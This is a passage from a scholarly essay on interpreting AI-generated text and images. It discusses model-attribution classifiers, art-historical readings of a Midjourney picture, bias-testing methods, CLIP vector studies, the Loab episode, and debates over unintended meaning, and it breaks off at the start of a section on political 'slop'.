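A classifier of this kind must assign every text to one of the models it was trained to recognize. Sun and colleagues added a sixth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, then left one model at a time out of the training and recorded which of the others the classifier assigned its texts to. When Grok was left out, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. If, hypothetically, half the texts in a collection came from models missing from the training, the classifier would misattribute all of them, and its overall accuracy could be no higher than 50%, however well it had done in the laboratory.

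Sun and colleagues treat these mistakes as a measure of similarity between models. The mistakes don't establish that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's answers. Such training would produce this result, but so might similar training data, raters with similar tastes, or ChatGPT-generated text on web pages. The classifier also had to assign Grok's answers to some model, and ChatGPT may only have been the least bad match.

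Sun and colleagues have deliberately produced such borrowing, though. When they trained two open models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. A confident attribution may therefore identify the model whose answers were in the training data rather than the model that wrote the text.

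Correctly identifying the model that wrote a text doesn't explain the model's habits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models. That helps a classifier recognise it, but the cause could be the original training data, raters who liked terse answers, or some reward that nobody expected to affect such words. Post-training doesn't create all the differences between models, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could also tell four open models apart before any post-training, with 87.3% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. To explain a particular habit, researchers need to compare the same model at different stages of training, as Juzek and Ward did for Llama's vocabulary, or have internal records like those OpenAI used to find the source of its goblins.

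## A portrait of "intellectual rigour": applying art-historical interpretation

Erwin Panofsky (1892–1968), a German art historian, used a picture's subject and symbols to infer the outlook of the society it came from, whereas Morelli attributed paintings without considering their meaning. Several scholars now interpret generated images in a way similar to Panofsky's.

*A media-materialist method for interpreting generative AI images* (2026), by Daniel Binns, a media scholar at RMIT University in Australia, includes a good picture for art-historical interpretation. Binns made it by giving the image generator Midjourney the prompt "intellectual rigor". *Jak analizować maszynowe obrazy?* (Wilkowski, 2026), which explains the method for Polish readers, describes a young man in glasses and office clothes sitting in a library over a large old book. The picture also contains a globe, more books,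 a second pair of glasses, a bright red apple and a skull.

### Three levels of meaning

Panofsky explained his method in *Studies in Iconology* (1939) with the example of an acquaintance who lifts his hat. Anyone can see a man making a gesture, but recognising it as a greeting takes knowledge of a custom. Someone who also knows the man's background and other habits may infer his outlook from the way he does it. An interpreter of pictures likewise describes what a picture shows, identifies the conventions it uses (iconography), and then asks what attitude of a period, class or nation it expresses (iconology). The painter may have been unaware of that attitude, so iconology is a form of symptomatic reading.

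Even describing Binns's picture involves interpretation. Calling the figure "a young man" assumes that viewers agree about the age and gender of someone who never existed. We could test this by asking several people to describe the picture without telling them the prompt. Only a series of images from the same prompt would show whether the skull is typical or an accident.

The iconography is familiar from European paintings of Saint Jerome and other scholars, often shown alone with their books and a skull on the desk as a reminder of death. Wilkowski sets the generated picture beside *Memento mori*, by the seventeenth-century painter Frans van Everbroeck. The apple's meaning is less clear, since it could be a pupil's gift to a teacher, the fruit of the tree of knowledge, or an object with no symbolic meaning. Tracing the picture to this tradition assumes that the skull and books appear together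 because they did in older pictures. If so, a series made from the same prompt should also contain other objects usually painted with skulls, such as hourglasses and burnt-down candles. If the skulls appeared beside anatomical charts instead, medical pictures would be a likelier source.

Binns finds "embedded echoes of academic masculinity" in the picture's outlook. The picture presents rigour as something a well-dressed man practises alone among old books, rather than, for example, as two women checking each other's measurements in a laboratory. That is a fair account of what the picture conveys, but it is evidence of an attitude to the intellect only if the man is there because of the words "intellectual rigor". Prompts such as "laziness" and "tenderness" would test this. If they also returned mostly men, the man would be Midjourney's default person, and his sex would not be evidence about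 ideas of the intellect in particular.

*On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (Jiang, 2026) draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between a symbol, which has its meaning by convention, and an index, which has a factual connection to its object, as smoke has to fire. The skull is a symbol of death for any viewer who knows the convention. It is an index of the training data only if captioned pictures of skulls helped cause it to appear, and a viewer can't establish that from knowledge of iconography.

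### What historians can look up

Panofsky checked his readings against texts and other pictures. One of his examples is a painting by the seventeenth-century Italian artist Francesco Maffei, in which a young woman holds a sword and a dish with a man's head on it. Salome received the head of John the Baptist on a dish, and Judith cut off the head of the general Holofernes with a sword, so one object seems out of place whichever woman this is. Panofsky found earlier pictures of Judith with a dish but none of Salome with a sword, and concluded that Maffei had painted Judith.

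His argument works because Maffei belonged to a tradition that allowed one substitution and not the other. An image generator can combine objects that no tradition combined. Wasielewski (2025), in *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, gives two Midjourney examples. Her prompt for a school classroom with a hotel bed in the middle produced what looks like a child's bed, with bright blue sheets and multicoloured pillows. Her prompt for trick-or-treaters in Christmas costumes produced a child in an orange reindeer suit and a house with a Christmas wreath on its door. She argues that generated images are abstractions. Each looks like a picture of particular things, but it condenses a large body of data, and associations with one part of a prompt spread to the others.

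Wasielewski shows only one image for each prompt, and some hotels have bright bedding. OpenAI's picture of two musicians, in which calling the guitarist Asian also changed the violinist, is a better-controlled example of the same effect. Wasielewski goes too far when she adds that no part of a generated image can be separated from the statistical whole, because a Getty watermark or a memorised photograph has an identifiable source. But her weaker point is still a problem for iconographers, because the apple in Binns's picture may come from pictures of classrooms and the skull from somewhere else, with no symbolic programme connecting them.

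Documents can refute an interpretation that fits a picture well. In 1934, Panofsky argued that Jan van Eyck's *Arnolfini Portrait*, signed and dated 1434, recorded the marriage of Giovanni Arnolfini and Jeanne Cenami. A document found in the 1990s shows that they married in 1447, six years after van Eyck died. Historians of painting can hope to find such documents because a painting has a maker who learned certain conventions, a date and place, often a patron, and sometimes contracts, letters and inventories. Binns's scholar has no painter and no sitter, so any interpretation of it has to be checked against other records.

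Midjourney's version number can partly replace the date. Other researchers can use it to test the same model, as long as the company still offers it, and to rule out training pictures made after that version. But they can't use it to assign the picture to a period, because one model can be trained on both a fifteenth-century panel and a recent stock photograph. The place has no good substitute. The languages and websites in a dataset show where its pictures circulated, but a single output may draw on many of them.

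A prompt log can serve some of the purposes of a patron's contract. A Renaissance contract might name the subject, the deadline and the quality of the blue pigment, whereas Binns's log contains two abstract words and leaves almost everything open. The log also omits the company that makes the image generator, which acts as a second patron when it decides what kind of picture its product should tend to produce. If the product rewrites prompts, the log may not contain the words that the model received.

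The dataset is the nearest equivalent to a painter's education. It can show that pictures of scholars with skulls were available to the model, much as an inventory can show that a painter owned a certain print, but not that the model depended on those pictures. Dai and Gifford's removal experiments suggest that the model seldom depends much on any single picture.

Binns has kept such records himself, noting the platform, prompt, settings and purpose of each image he generated over almost three years. But he also says that his method works "archaeologically", when nobody knows the prompt, because visual traces "can be read backwards". This is risky. Inferring a male default from the scholar's portrait, for example, requires the log, because a user who typed "young Hamlet as a modern student in a library" might well have received a similar man with a similar skull. That user would have asked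 for the man, so his presence would be no evidence of what Midjourney associates with the intellect.

### Dataset, model, interface and prompt

Binns traces the features of an image to four layers: dataset, model, interface and prompt. Each is a possible cause, so his scheme is easier to test by experiment than Panofsky's levels.

Binns infers from the man's appearance that men dominate the pictures in the dataset associated with words such as "intellect" and "academia". He also infers that the model drew on reproductions of oil paintings and on professional portraits. This assumes that the relevant pictures have such words in their captions and that the outputs keep the proportions of the data. The audits of occupations showed the second assumption to be unsafe.

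A data search could partly check the inference, because Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* reports that Midjourney trained in part on LAION-5B, a version of the open web collection. A researcher could find the images whose captions mention intellectual rigour or similar qualities and count how many show men, women or no people. If women were as common as men, Binns would be wrong about this part of the data. The researcher would need to separate captions that mention gender from those that don't, since Binns's prompt didn't mention it. Museums could look for the oil paintings. Itävuori's *The Computational Approach to Aesthetics* proposes searches of LAION-5B that the Tate, for example, could use to find evidence that developers had trained on its images.

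Filtering complicates the search. Binns analyses a collection from Wikipedia that people curated and LAION-Aesthetics, which consists of web images that a program had scored as attractive. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the scoring program in *The Algorithmic Gaze* and found that it favours images whose captions mention women. If Midjourney's developers used a similar filter, the male scholar appeared in spite of it. A male default is therefore poor evidence that men dominate the training data as a whole. The audit doesn't refute Binns, though, because the favoured pictures could be fashion portraits that include few scholars.

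The art historian Leonardo Impett would apply iconology to the dataset. As Foka (2026) summarises his argument in *Playing Bias*, training sets resemble photographic archives and contain a "visual ideology" that a count of disparities doesn't capture. Panofsky's third level suits a dataset better than a single output, because a dataset has captions, sources and dates that a historian can look up. However, the result is an interpretation of the dataset, and applying it to a particular picture still requires evidence.

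The skull belongs to Binns's model layer, which covers the connections a model forms between words and pictures. He suggests that captions may have linked "rigor" with seriousness, austerity or even mortality. A simpler possibility is that the model linked the word to "rigor mortis", the stiffness of a corpse. The skull could also have come from old pictures of scholars, regardless of the word "rigor", or appeared by chance. Changing the prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

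| Prompt | If "rigor" brings the skull | If pictures of scholars bring it | If it was a fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| "intellectual rigor" | often | often | rarely |
| "intellectual thoroughness" | rarely | often | rarely |
| "rigor on a factory floor" | often | rarely | rarely |

Suppose that 20 of 50 images prompted with "intellectual rigor" contained a skull, compared with 5 of 50 prompted with "intellectual thoroughness" (invented figures). The difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 46. That would be good evidence that the word matters. Deciding whether mortality or the phrase "rigor mortis" explains the skulls would take a further search of the captions.

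The interface includes the default settings and the way a product presents its results. Binns argues that platforms steer users towards certain looks. The portrait's resemblance to an oil painting could therefore come from Midjourney's usual style and have nothing to do with intellect. A researcher can test this by requesting something unrelated, such as a bicycle, under the same settings, and then repeating both requests in "raw" mode, which reduces the automatic styling. Midjourney also normally offers four images per request, so a user who keeps one has chosen it over three others.

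Binns thinks that when a prompt has no definite subject, the model defaults to literal symbols and figures. If so, abstract prompts should produce more emblematic objects than concrete prompts such as "a botanist labelling seeds". Someone who doesn't know which kind of prompt produced each image should count the objects.

These tests could show which words and settings produce the scholar, but outsiders would have to retrain Midjourney to find out how much of the result comes from the dataset and how much from the model.

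### Changing one cue at a time

Amalia Foka, who has taught a course on AI and art at the University of Ioannina in Greece, turned art-historical interpretation into a way to test text-to-image models. For *A Framework for Critical Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024), she wrote a long prompt based on the *Arnolfini Portrait* and gave it to DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. She noted that DALL-E omitted or misrepresented the single lit candle, the figurine of Saint Margaret and the convex mirror, and concluded that it had a limited understanding of the painting's symbolism.

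But the prompt mentioned neither a candle nor Saint Margaret. It asked for "many symbolic objects" that signify wealth and others "with religious implications", so a crucifix would have met the request. Only the mirror is a fair test. When Foka asked for modern versions, DALL-E and Midjourney added what she calls orientalist elements, and she suspected a bias in their training data. The prompt's "wealthy merchant" could also have contributed, and replacing the merchant with a banker would have been an easy way to check. Foka warns that such analysis is subjective and that prompts reflect their writers' assumptions.

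Another of her early comparisons was between "A photo of the face of a housekeeper", a prompt from the audit by Bianchi and colleagues, and a much longer prompt inspired by Kehinde Wiley, an American artist who paints Black sitters in the grand manner of old European portraits. The longer prompt included the dignity of "a lifetime of domestic labor", worn hands and a vibrant flower. The systems produced images of elderly people of colour. Foka attributes their age to the word "lifetime", but the prompts differed in so many ways that it is hard to say what caused anything else in the images.

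Her 2026 study has a stricter rule, which she calls BiasSlot. Two prompts differ only in one cue, such as gender, age or ethnicity. Students apply it in the last of three classroom games. In the first, Interpret, teams compare a famous artwork with two or three generated images. They earn one point for an observation ("the figure's hands are empty"), two for an interpretation and two for a testable hypothesis about the model. In Interrogate, they write prompts against a stereotype and vary one part at a time. In Expose, each team writes three pairs of prompts under the BiasSlot rule and adds an unexpected motif to all six. Students record the prompts and, where the product allows it, the model version and the seed, a number that fixes the starting noise.

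Foka tried the games with 15 fine-arts students in six three-hour classes. For Expose, they asked for images of male and female carpenters with ballet as the motif. Foka reports that the men consistently looked competent and well equipped, while the women had flowing hair, dramatic lighting and decorative poses.

If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the man would be better equipped in all three of a team's pairs one time in eight. For all 12 pairs that four teams should have produced, the chance would be one in 4,096. But Foka doesn't give a count, and similar prompts sent to the same few systems aren't fully independent.

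The ballet motif also makes the pairs harder to interpret. It keeps the wording constant, but ballet has its own stereotypes. Pictures of female dancers may contain more loose hair and stage lighting than pictures of male ones, so the contrast could come from ballet as much as from carpentry. Generating the same pairs without ballet would separate the two, and Foka plans tests of this kind. Even a perfect pair wouldn't show which of Binns's layers caused the contrast.

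Foka's pilot was about teaching, and she measured the students' work. Working in teams, they wrote 22 short memos, averaging about 173 words. Each memo linked an observation to an interpretation at least twice. Foka concludes that the games increased the rate and quality of testable claims. But she had no memos from before the games or from a class taught another way, and her instructions asked for visual evidence, a hypothesis and a follow-up test. The memos show that students could do the exercise, not that they had improved. She coded the memos alone and calls the findings "illustrative".

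The pilot also did not measure whether the students' hypotheses were true. One team's hypothesis, that the model tends to associate power with male figures, is testable, but establishing it would take many more images than a class can make. The games do have a practical advantage over much published criticism, because students must write down the next test along with their interpretation.

### Common patterns and historical styles

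In *A Medium That Thinks*, the media theorist Lev Manovich makes a different complaint about critics of generated images, that treating generative AI as a social phenomenon or an ethical problem tells us little about its specific properties as a medium. He regards a bias towards common patterns as one of these properties. He has also described a default "house style" that appears when the user gives no specific instruction. On this view, the scholar among his books is more a typical result of a vague prompt than a statement about the intellect.

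Maria Giulia Dondero, who studies visual semiotics, finds this too simple. She would ask a generator to imitate established styles and look for what resists imitation, which she calls the "hand of the machine". In *How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game?* (Deliège, Marlot et al., 2025), she and her colleagues then tested how well Midjourney imitates such styles. They used version 6 to generate 20 images from each of 15 short prompts. Five named a movement, as in "A cubist painting", and ten named a painter, including Picasso, Monet, Hilma af Klint and Dorothea Tanning.

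Three experts rated the images and the corresponding historical works on nine scales from 0 to 100, such as sharp to blurred and painterly to photographic. For each scale, they gave an interval that should contain about 95% of the works. Deliège and colleagues converted each interval into a mean m and a standard deviation s, then calculated

Δ = (m₂ − m₁) ÷ s₁ and R = s₂ ÷ s₁,

where 1 stands for the historical works and 2 for the generated images. Δ measures how far the generated images have shifted, and R how varied they are by comparison. If an expert placed Monet's paintings between 30 and 50 and the imitations between 35 and 45 (invented ratings), Δ would be 0 and R would be 0.5. Deliège and colleagues call a result a stereotype when R is below two thirds and Δ lies between −2 and 2, because the imitations then cover only a narrow part of the original range.

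The experts disagreed widely. By one expert's ratings, 59% of the 135 comparisons were bad matches and 32% were stereotypes. By another's, 61% were fair and 21% excellent. The third expert's ratings fell in between, with 26% excellent, 35% fair and 33% stereotypes. When Deliège and colleagues compared the ratings scale by scale, they found significant disagreement about shift or variety on every scale except sharpness. With 15 comparisons per expert, the lack of significant disagreement on sharpness is weak evidence of agreement. If specialists differ this much about visible form, a single critic's account of a generated picture's style is an uncertain basis for claims about what caused it.

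The many stereotypes fit Manovich's view, but the study's design made them more likely. All 20 imitations of Monet came from the same one-sentence prompt, whereas Monet painted haystacks, cathedrals and water lilies over some sixty years. Prompts that named a range of subjects might have produced more varied images. The experts also knew which images were generated, and they rated the historical works largely from their own knowledge, not from a fixed sample. In early trials, even non-experts could easily tell the generated images from the real paintings. Deliège and colleagues think this is partly because known paintings are easy to recognise and partly because of the hand of the machine. Using little-known paintings would help to separate these explanations.

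Automatic scores would remove the disagreement between experts, but they may measure the wrong thing. Jiang argues that most of them reward surface quality and literal agreement with the prompt, and so miss meaning that depends on convention. The proposed alternative, SemJudge, compares the reconstructed meanings of the prompt and the image, and its scores agree more closely with human judgements. But it assesses whether a picture conveys what its user intended, so a picture could score perfectly and reveal nothing about the training data.

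### Vector spaces as the object of study

Impett and the media scholar Fabian Offert think that critics should examine how models organise pictures and concepts, as Offert and Phan also argued after the DALL·E 2 episode. Impett and Offert (2023), in *There Is a Digital Art History*, work with CLIP, whose lists of numbers, or vectors, represent texts as well as images. The usual measure of how well an image vector a fits a text vector b is the cosine of the angle between them:

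similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Impett and Offert took 10,000 Google Street View images at regular intervals across Paris and used CLIP to measure how well each matched "A photo of Paris". Landmarks and the grand boulevards of the centre scored highest, and the outskirts scored much lower. The image rated most "dystopian" showed the inside of a laser tag venue. All the images were of Paris, so the differences in score reveal how CLIP represents the city, which Impett and Offert connect with tourism and national identity.

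They also plotted 1,000 works from the Art Institute of Chicago by their similarity to "naked" and to "nude". The art historian Kenneth Clark associated nakedness with embarrassment and the nude with a balanced, confident body. Most works scored similarly on both words. Among the exceptions, Jules Joseph Lefebvre's reclining *Odalisque* scored higher on "nude", while classical male sculptures scored higher on "naked", although Clark counted such figures among the finest nudes.

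This experiment is harder to interpret than the one on Paris, because there is no independent fact about which works are nudes. The pattern could reflect CLIP's associations, the museum's collection or the difference between painting and sculpture. Impett and Offert accept this, and their main point is that anyone who analyses images with such a model is also analysing the model.

In *Vector Media*, a later conference talk, Impett and Offert (2025) argue that the path from training data to a trained model is "messy and indirect", and that bias also lies in how a model represents things. They propose studying vector spaces, and the machine visual culture these contain, to complement the study of datasets. They use the term "neural exchange value" for the value that cultural objects acquire once a model can represent them as vectors and compare them with anything else. A model can then compare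 an altarpiece with a stock photograph or a caption, but the altarpiece's patron, chapel and date, the facts on which Panofsky's method relied, are lost unless something in the picture or its caption indicates them.

Their approach suggests a test that can't be done with Binns's picture alone. A researcher could photograph men and women at the same desk, with the same books, clothes and lighting, and use CLIP to measure how closely each photograph matches "intellectual rigor". If the men scored consistently higher, the association between men and intellectual rigour would exist in CLIP's vector space, independently of any house style or choice among four results. That finding would be directly relevant to early versions of Stable Diffusion, which use CLIP to process prompts, but relevant to Midjourney only if its model organises these concepts similarly.

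## Loab: interpreting an image that nobody intended

In April 2022, the artist Steph Maj Swanson, who works as Supercomposite, asked an image generator for the opposite of a logo and got pictures of a distressed-looking older woman. She called the woman Loab and told the story in a Twitter thread that September. The first post had nearly 80,000 likes by the time *‘Haunted’ AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) discussed it. Unlike the prompt for Binns's scholar, which mentioned the intellect, Swanson's prompt didn't ask for a woman. The pictures therefore raise the question of whether an image can mean something that no one meant by it and, if so, how an interpretation of it could be wrong.

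### Asking for the opposite

A negative prompt tells an image generator to move away from a phrase. One way to do this is to reverse guidance, which combines the noise estimates made with the prompt (eₚ) and without it (e₀):

estimate used = e₀ + w(eₚ − e₀).

Each step makes the picture fit the prompt better if the weight w is positive and worse if it is negative. Products implement this weighting in different ways, and Swanson has not said which product she used.

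She began with the prompt "Brando::-1", a request for the opposite of the actor Marlon Brando, and got a logo with a city skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". To see whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando, she typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". The pictures she got all seemed to show the same woman, with red patches on her cheeks. One of them contained letters that looked like "loab", so she named the woman Loab.

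Unlike negating a number twice, Swanson's two reversals didn't lead back to the start, because the second applied to a few words about the logo and not to the logo itself. A phrase also has no single opposite. A horse, a cheese and a weeping woman all fail to match "skyline logo", and a negative weight steers the model away from that phrase without determining what appears instead. That depends on the model's tendencies and the starting noise.

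Swanson then used pictures as prompts. She combined one of Loab with a friend's picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, added no text, and got scenes of gore. She combined the results with more pictures and reported that almost all the resulting images contained a recognisable Loab, who sometimes came back after disappearing. Swanson blamed "some kind of emergent statistical accident" that had placed the woman close to macabre imagery in what the model had learned.

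### What other people could check

Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?* reports that Swanson would not identify the model she had used but said that Loab existed in several. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* reports that she withheld the name because she didn't want to start a trend of people making gory pictures with the same tools.

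That is a respectable reason, but it makes the finding very hard to repeat. The same words produce different pictures in different models, and often in different versions of one model, so someone who tries Swanson's prompt and gets something else learns almost nothing about her report. In *"LOAB :: -1" in the flesh*, a forum thread started by the user SVSUKE, one participant identifies the prompt's notation as Midjourney's, and another reports getting no Loab from either Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Without the model's name, nobody can search its training data for similar faces either. Crungus, a male monster that the streamer Guy Kelly had found shortly before, was much easier to check because Kelly had typed that made-up word into a free generator, Craiyon, and anyone could do the same.

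Swanson's statement that Loab exists in several models may also mean less than it seems to. The example in her thread is a version of Stable Diffusion that makes variations of an uploaded picture. Given a picture of Loab, such a program should produce more pictures of her. It would be much more surprising if a second model produced her from words alone.

The same problem affects Loab's persistence, because the pictures Swanson crossed already contained her. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that she appears in 30% of the pictures from each crossing and that the generator returns four at a time. If an artist continues from a randomly chosen picture each time, Loab will appear in the chosen picture five crossings in a row 0.24% of the time. If the artist continues from a picture of Loab whenever there is one, that rises to 25%. If Swanson's "almost all" is accurate, such selection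 isn't needed to explain the persistence, but she showed only some of the thousand or more images she said she had. A control would be to cross another striking face with the same pictures, equally often, and count how many of the resulting pictures resemble it.

Critics quoted by Smithsonian Magazine asked why the generator associated an older woman with horror, and one accused Swanson of "stigmatizing disability". But the woman's age may have had little to do with the gore. Pfefferkorn and Sunde describe the first published picture as showing blacked-out eyes, a scarred neck and a distorted stuffed animal in a plaster cast. The picture already looks like a still from a horror film, and that alone could produce more horror when it is combined with other pictures. Someone could test this by combining the glass tunnel with ordinary portraits of older women, with and without red cheeks, and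 with portraits of young men, then counting the gory results.

### A spirit or a default

Swanson wrote that Loab "haunts" the images and called her the first cryptid of latent space, meaning a creature like the Loch Ness monster. She has also said that Loab isn't really haunted. Pfefferkorn and Sunde compare the episode to the spirit photography of William Mumler. He sold Americans portraits with ghostly figures of their dead relatives in the 1860s, when many families were mourning soldiers killed in the Civil War. His customers trusted the camera as a scientific instrument, which made the ghosts more convincing. Talk of latent space can have a similar effect, because it makes a list of numbers sound like a place where someone might live.

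A plainer explanation is that Swanson reached an arbitrary region of the model's image space and kept exploring it because the face was striking. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues showed in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) that a generator can return nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts. They gave Midjourney 130 prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including Finnish and Tagalog words, web addresses and misspellings such as "tractoajrte". They found ten recurring pictures among the 520 results, one of them a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

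All 520 images had the same seed, which could have made them more alike. But Simonen and colleagues also examined 757,728 images that Midjourney had made from ordinary users' short prompts, and these images would normally have had different seeds. They grouped images that looked alike, discarded groups whose prompts shared words or subjects, and again found recurring pictures. They think that a model defaults to generic patterns when a prompt contains little information, though they couldn't inspect Midjourney's model to confirm this.

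Swanson's prompt also gave the model little information, since it contained only two nonsense words and a logo to avoid. A recurring face is unsurprising, then, although unfamiliar words and negative weights may not work the same way. This account doesn't explain why the model produced that particular face, but it does explain why people heard about it, since an artist who kept getting an ordinary object, such as a teapot, would probably have tried another prompt.

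Vice wondered whether Loab was only a product of people's desire to see patterns in noise. Pareidolia is seeing faces in things like clouds or stains, and apophenia is the wider tendency to find connections between unrelated things. The pictures of Loab do show a face, so this isn't pareidolia. Apophenia is more plausible, because viewers have to decide that several faces belong to one woman and that her story links them.

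Moulthrop's *Parrots on a Wet, Black Bough* (2026) shows how easily this happens. Moulthrop asked Stable Diffusion for a "Portrait of Claire Tourneur", a character in a Wim Wenders film, and got four women. When he rearranged them by the apparent age of the photographs, they suggested one woman's life from the 1930s or 1940s to the 1960s or 1970s. Of the 24 possible orders, he had picked the one that made a story, and he admits that the resemblance is far from perfect. To test the resemblance in Loab's case, people who had never heard of her could judge which pairs of pictures show the same person, with some pictures taken from Swanson's series and some of other red-cheeked women.

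### A poem on the beach

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels made the best-known argument against unintended meaning in "Against Theory" (1982). In their thought experiment, someone walking on a beach finds lines in the sand that spell out the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal". The walker can read it without thinking about who wrote it, so words seem able to have meaning without an author. Then a wave washes up and leaves behind the second stanza.

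The walker might decide that the sea is alive or the dead poet is at work, and in either case somebody meant the words. But if the waves made the marks by accident, Knapp and Michaels argue, the marks only resemble words. The walker had assumed an author all along. A text's meaning, they conclude, is "simply identical to the author's intended meaning", so critics who look for one are already looking for the other. Knapp and Michaels applied this to computers even then. If nothing can be language without intention, the only question about a computer that seems to speak is whether it can intend anything.

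One could object that the walker understands the stanza and could paraphrase it, whoever or whatever made it. Knapp and Michaels can reply that such a paraphrase states what a person would have meant by those words. The dispute matters most when readers disagree, as critics long have over whether Wordsworth's second stanza is bleak or consoling. They can be right or wrong about what he meant if he wrote it, but it's hard to see what would make either reading correct if waves produced it.

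In June 2023, Critical Inquiry, the journal that had published the essay, revived the argument and applied it to language models in an online forum, *Again Theory* (2023). The forum's subtitle mentions "stochastic parrots", the name Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave language models in 2021 because the models combine words "without any reference to meaning". Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, points out that Knapp and Michaels's position implies that a chatbot's texts aren't really texts, and that people who find meaning in them are under a delusion, though perhaps a harmless one.

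The literary scholar Ted Underwood took the other side. Underwood (2021) had already objected that the parrots paper treats meaning as something one individual intends to convey to another, which is only part of what language does. In his contribution to the forum, *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, he argues that the success of language models supports theories that treat meaning as collective, such as those of Claude Lévi-Strauss and Michel Foucault. He finds it ironic that humanists who were taught Foucault now defend individual intention when they argue against language models.

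The models' success is good evidence that much of what makes sentences intelligible lies in patterns many speakers share. It doesn't refute Knapp and Michaels, who never denied that a machine or a wave could produce perfect sentences. Bunz (2026) similarly argues in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* that the meaning language models calculate has a fundamentally different place in the world from the meaning of human language, even when the two look alike.

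Michaels was still defending his position in December 2025, in an essay about novels. In *What if?*, Bewes replies that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. He cites Toni Morrison's *Playing in the Dark*, which finds the history of African Americans in books by Poe, Cather and Hemingway, whatever those writers intended. Bewes also suspects that Michaels has stretched "intention" to cover everything a work expresses. If so, no counterexample can refute the claim that all meaning is intended, but the claim no longer rules out much.

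### What would count as misreading Loab

For Knapp and Michaels, the letters "loab" in the original picture are like the marks on the beach. They weren't a word until Swanson used them as a name. The argument applies less clearly to the woman, because a picture can resemble a face without any convention linking the two. But if nobody was depicting her, a viewer who calls her a murderer and one who calls her a victim are both inventing a story, and neither is misreading the picture.

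One way to restore meaning is to attribute it to the person who wrote the prompts and chose the results. Knapp and Michaels could accept that a walker who photographs the poem on the beach and sends it to a grieving friend is saying something with it. Swanson similarly chose, named and arranged the pictures, and introduced them as "a true horror story". In the thread she had "discovered" Loab, but her website, Supercomposite Images, now credits her as Loab's "creator". On this view, someone who takes the thread as a sincere warning about a demon has misread it. The view gives no meaning to the first picture before Swanson chose it, because all she had hoped to see was Marlon Brando.

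Underwood's collective account suggests another answer, that the picture inherits its meaning from conventions in the training data. Black eyes and a scarred neck signify menace in horror films, so a viewer who took the picture for a cheerful family snapshot would be mistaken. Comparing it with other films could confirm this, as at Panofsky's second level of interpretation. The red cheeks are harder to interpret because they could come from horror make-up or from a medical photograph of rosacea, a common skin condition. Nothing in the picture establishes which convention applies, and the model may have mixed the two.

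If meaning instead comes from viewers, almost no response is a mistake. Pfefferkorn and Sunde find the figure androgynous, with stubble on the lip and jaw, and think it significant that commentators followed Swanson in seeing a woman. In later pictures Loab appears with dead or injured children, and many people saw a murderous mother, though she could equally be a grieving one. On this view, both responses are legitimate. A viewer could still go wrong by overlooking the stubble, or by claiming that most people see a killer when a survey would show that they don't.

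The appeal to conventions best explains the first picture, because it means viewers can misread the picture even though it has no author. But the agreement among commentators is weak support for this explanation, since they had read Swanson's introduction before they saw the face. Showing the picture to people who haven't read the thread would reveal how much of the horror comes from the picture itself. Even a clear result wouldn't make the picture a comment on older women, because nobody intended it as one.

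### Footprints

A footprint in sand can show the size of a foot and the direction of a walk, although the walker didn't intend to communicate anything. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished this kind of meaning from the intended kind in 1957. If spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and nobody means anything by the spots. But somebody rings a bus bell three times to mean that the bus is full, and the bus may not be full.

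An image can be evidence of how it was made even if nobody meant anything by it. When Stable Diffusion put a garbled "Getty Images" on an image of a temple garden, the mark was strong evidence that the model had trained on Getty's pictures, although nobody was claiming that Getty owned the image. On Knapp and Michaels's view, the mark wasn't even writing. Moulthrop makes a related point about a picture of a head framed like a phone screen, which Stable Diffusion made from the single word "metaselfie". He writes that it has no meaning as intentional expression, "but that does not make it insignificant".

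So a person can accept everything in "Against Theory" and still ask what caused Loab. The published pictures support only the conclusion that some model, given an unusual prompt, returned similar faces several times. The thread's likes show that many people were ready to enjoy a ghost story about AI, but they don't show where the face came from. Bruhn and Weinstock (2025), in *Generativität*, describe early AI pictures as mirrors of a society and of what it expected to see.

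The missing evidence is hard to get from new models. Swanson predicted that people would share so many pictures of Loab that later models would learn to draw her. If a model trained after September 2022 draws a red-cheeked woman when someone types "Loab", the most likely reason is that its training data included those pictures alongside her name.

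## Slop and political imagery: inferring the state of a society

Much writing about "slop" describes it as a mirror of a society, as Bruhn and Weinstock describe early AI pictures. "Slop" is a popular word for generated material that people find low-quality, plentiful and unwelcome. Westbrook (2026) notes in *AI Slop’s carnival of (im)possibilities* that the word meant soft mud in the 1700s and food waste in the 1800s, and that the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made it word of the year for 2025. The genre's emblem is "Shrimp Jesus", a kind of Facebook picture that merges Christ with shellfish. According to Scripps News' *A cautionary tale*, it has become a warning about scammers.

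Politicians post generated images too. "AI: The New Aesthetics of Fascism", a February 2025 essay by Gareth Watkins in *New Socialist*, lists examples. Benjamin Netanyahu presented a vision of Gaza with a bullet train to Neom, a city planned in Saudi Arabia. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, regularly showed generated pictures to his 5.9 million Instagram followers. Britain's Labour Party posted a video of its policies as animals and then had to take it down. In May 2025, Donald Trump posted a generated portrait of himself as pope, and the White House reposted it.

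### Critics' diagnoses

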